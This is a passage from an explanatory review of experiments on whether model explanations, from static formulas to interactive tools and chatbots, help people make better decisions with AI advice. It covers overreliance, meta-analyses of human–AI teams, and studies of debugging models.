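| Two features, visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight features, visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two features, hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

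People who saw the two-feature formula were much better at predicting the model's output. But they didn't follow the model more closely than people who used the eight-feature version with its formula hidden, and the four groups' price estimates were about equally accurate. All four groups would have done better on these apartments by copying the model.

The last two apartments tested whether people would notice a large mistake. Both formulas added $350,000 for each bathroom, so they greatly overpriced a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the formula gave estimates significantly closer to that inflated price than people who couldn't, even though the cause of the mistake was on their screens. For the other unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who saw the formula made larger errors than those who didn't, and people without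 any model did better than people with one.

A second experiment with 750 people and prices a tenth as high gave similar results. In the third, people estimated each price before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula disappeared. In the fourth, it disappeared when a message warned people that an apartment was unusual. The researchers suspect that the formula had overwhelmed people with so much detail that they didn't notice the odd layout. If so, transparency is harmful mainly when it distracts people from the case they are judging, and a lender could prevent much of the harm by flagging unusual applicants.

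### Do interactive explanations improve decisions?

Those formulas were static, but Cheng and colleagues had found that people understood a model better when they could change a record and watch the prediction update. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, tested whether this kind of interaction also improves decisions.

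The study used three tasks, with 1,296 people in each. In the first, people predicted whether a defendant would break the terms of release before trial. In the second, they predicted whether a defendant would commit another crime within two years. In the third, they guessed someone's profession from a short biography. Everyone judged 20 cases, ten of which differed from the model's training data, such as defendants younger than any in that data. Some people saw static highlights of the important features. Others could edit a defendant's details, or delete words from a biography, and see how the prediction changed. A control group had no help.

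| Task | Familiar cases: people alone | Familiar cases: model alone | Unfamiliar cases: people alone | Unfamiliar cases: model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release before trial | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Another crime | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

On familiar cases, people did significantly worse than the model alone, whatever help they had. The gap was smaller on unfamiliar cases, but no group significantly outperformed the model. Interactive explanations didn't lead to better decisions than static ones, and they didn't make people significantly less likely to follow wrong predictions. People also took longer with interactive explanations, 12 minutes compared with 7 in the other conditions. Even so, they found the model's help more useful with interactive explanations in both tasks about defendants.

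Interaction may also have drawn people's attention to the wrong features. In the pretrial release task, people with interactive explanations were less likely to say they had relied on the three features most closely related to the outcome. In the reoffending task, they were more likely to cite race and sex as features they had used. Liu and colleagues warn that interaction might reinforce existing biases, although they note that race was one of the strongest predictors in that dataset.

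### Conversations about a loan

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested explanations of a model's advice on loan decisions. Each of the 306 participants judged ten applications, first alone and then with the model's advice, which was right 70% of the time. One group saw only the model's prediction. A second also had a dashboard with several of the methods described earlier, including partial dependence, counterfactuals and a form for trying other values. Two more groups got the same explanations by choosing questions from menus in a chat window, and one version of the chat steered participants towards the features they had relied on. The last group could ask a chatbot based on GPT-4 anything they liked.

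| Help | Agreed with the model | Switched when the model was right and they were wrong | Held firm when they were right and the model was wrong | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 74% | 35% | 57% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 86% | 50% | 29% | 65% |
| Menus | 89% | 60% | 23% | 67% |
| Menus with steering | 85% | 52% | 26% | 64% |
| Chatbot | 89% | 48% | 11% | 63% |

All four groups with explanations agreed with the model significantly more often than the group without them, and were significantly more likely to replace a correct answer with the model's wrong one. Only the group with plain menus was significantly more likely to switch to the model's correct answers. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

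According to the paper's abstract, conversation gave people a better understanding than the dashboard did, but the test of this hypothesis did not support it. People who used the chatbot were significantly worse at identifying the model's most important features than the other groups that received explanations. They also spent the most time on the study, about an hour on average, compared with 34 minutes for the dashboard group.

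He and colleagues conclude that the explanations caused overreliance, meaning people followed the model when it was wrong. However, someone who always copied the model would have been 70% accurate, better than any group's average, despite scoring zero for holding firm. Based on the averages in the table, people who overruled the model were right only about 35% of the time in the group without explanations and 18% in the chatbot group. Most participants would therefore have done better to follow the model more often.

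The more serious problem is that the explanations seem to have made people more likely to accept the model's predictions without helping them tell good predictions from bad. With a less accurate model, the same displays could have made decisions much worse. GPT-4 is also several generations old, and a current chatbot might give better explanations or might only be more persuasive.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

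He and colleagues suggest that the explanations created the illusion of explanatory depth, the overconfidence described earlier, but their experiment didn't test for it directly. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues did test for it in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), with 40 people in supervised sessions and 107 online. Participants saw explanations of individual predictions and tried to work out how the whole model behaved. The explanations came from SHAP, a popular method that divides a prediction into a contribution from each feature. Participants rated their understanding lower after the researchers had tested it. Loan officers normally face no such test, so their false confidence could last.

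People can also draw conclusions that an explanation doesn't support. Xuan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, an online experiment with 200 participants. Some of the explanations that people found easiest to understand, such as rankings of feature importance, were also especially easy to misread, and people tended to be overconfident in their misreadings. For example, a lender might see a chart showing that income contributed most to one applicant's score and conclude that income matters most for everyone, even though the chart covers only that applicant.

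### Results across many experiments

A single experiment may have used an unusually poor explanation or an unsuitable task, so it helps to combine many. In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) pooled results from 27 articles about decisions with a fixed set of options. People who had a model's advice with explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help, but only 0.09 standard deviations better than people who had the advice alone. With a difference that small, a randomly chosen person with explanations would outperform a randomly chosen person with the advice alone about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if explanations made no difference.

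Even this small gain may be an overestimate. When Haag excluded the studies with a high risk of bias, the effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Counterfactuals had an average effect of almost exactly zero.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, analysed 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Explanations did not significantly change the result. Which of the two was better at the task mattered much more. When people were better than the AI, the combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone, but when the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone.

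Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI, which would explain the pattern.

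### Were the experiments unfair to the tools?

Defenders of interactive explanations can object that these experiments mostly involved lay people with little practice, making decisions that the model already made better than they did. The last point has the most support. Vaccaro and colleagues' results show that relative skill matters a great deal, and Buschmeyer, Zenner and Hatfield (2024) similarly concluded from 44 articles about experts that an expert and an AI together can outperform either alone only if both perform at similar, high levels. Similar levels alone may not be enough. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, people and the model were almost equally accurate on unfamiliar cases about release before trial, but both were close to guessing, and combining them did not significantly help.

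The evidence on practice is suggestive. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed the studies in Vaccaro and colleagues' review. The typical study had one session, about 30 cases and no practice. Only 10 of the 74 studies had conditions where people learned the correct answer after each case. Without that feedback, people have no good way to learn which explanations accompany the model's mistakes.

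When people had explanations but no feedback, the person and the AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they did 0.30 better, but this estimate comes from only 24 results and its interval includes zero. No study varied the feedback itself, as Berger and colleagues acknowledge, so the difference may have other causes. Feedback also didn't prevent the problem with the New York apartments, although people had seen the real prices of ten practice apartments. A lender's staff may wait years to find out whether a loan was a mistake, so they would learn slowly even on the job.

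The point about lay people has mixed support. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between types of participants. However, *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports that factory workers inspecting products and radiologists examining chest X-rays did better when a heatmap showed which parts of an image had influenced the AI than when they saw only its prediction. A heatmap may be especially useful to experts because they can check the marked spot for a defect themselves. A chart showing that income lowered an applicant's score gives a loan officer no comparable way to check whether the applicant will repay.

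### Can people find faults in a model?

Another reply is that many interactive tools are meant for finding faults, which these experiments did not test. Liu and colleagues say they designed their displays to help lay people make decisions, not to help data scientists debug models. The two goals also call for different standards, because a data scientist who finds one bug can improve every later prediction. A debugging tool may therefore be useful even if it rarely finds anything.

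Even experts can misread the displays. Kaur, Nori and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), first interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work. They then watched 11 data scientists try to uncover such problems with either SHAP or InterpretML, and surveyed 197 more. InterpretML plots the curves of additive models like the one for pneumonia. The data scientists often trusted the tools too much and misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

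*A Comprehensive Review on Financial Explainable AI* (2023) suggests confirmation bias as one possible reason. Someone who has spent a long time building a model may readily accept an explanation that fits what they already believe. This could also be why the professionals who used Gamut were eager to rationalize its explanations. But Kaur and colleagues' study doesn't show that the tools made people worse at finding problems, because it didn't measure how many problems the same people would have found without the tools.

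Other tests are more encouraging. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) cites Kulesza and colleagues (2015) as evidence that people get better at debugging a model when their idea of how it works matches its real behaviour. This is the most direct support for the idea that understanding a model helps people find its faults.

In *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a flawed image model to tell wolves from huskies. They used photographs in which only the wolves had snow behind them, so the model learned to detect snow. They then showed 27 students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, first without explanations and then with explanations that highlighted the parts of each picture the model had used.

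| Students' answers (of 27) | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the model | 10 | 3 |
| Mentioned snow as something the model might use | 12 | 25 |

Because the researchers knew what was wrong with the model, they could check whether the students had found the real fault, which isn't possible in most case studies. But no control group looked at the same pictures a second time without explanations, and the students may have guessed something was wrong when the researchers asked them again. Snow is also easy to recognize in a photograph, while a fault in a loan table, such as two swapped columns, could be much harder to see in a chart of feature contributions.

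The students also never saw a sound model, so the test can't show how often explanations lead people to see faults that aren't there. These false alarms matter when a tool lets users change the model directly. A doctor who flattens a curve because it looks implausible may correct an error like the one about asthma, or may remove a real pattern and make the model worse.
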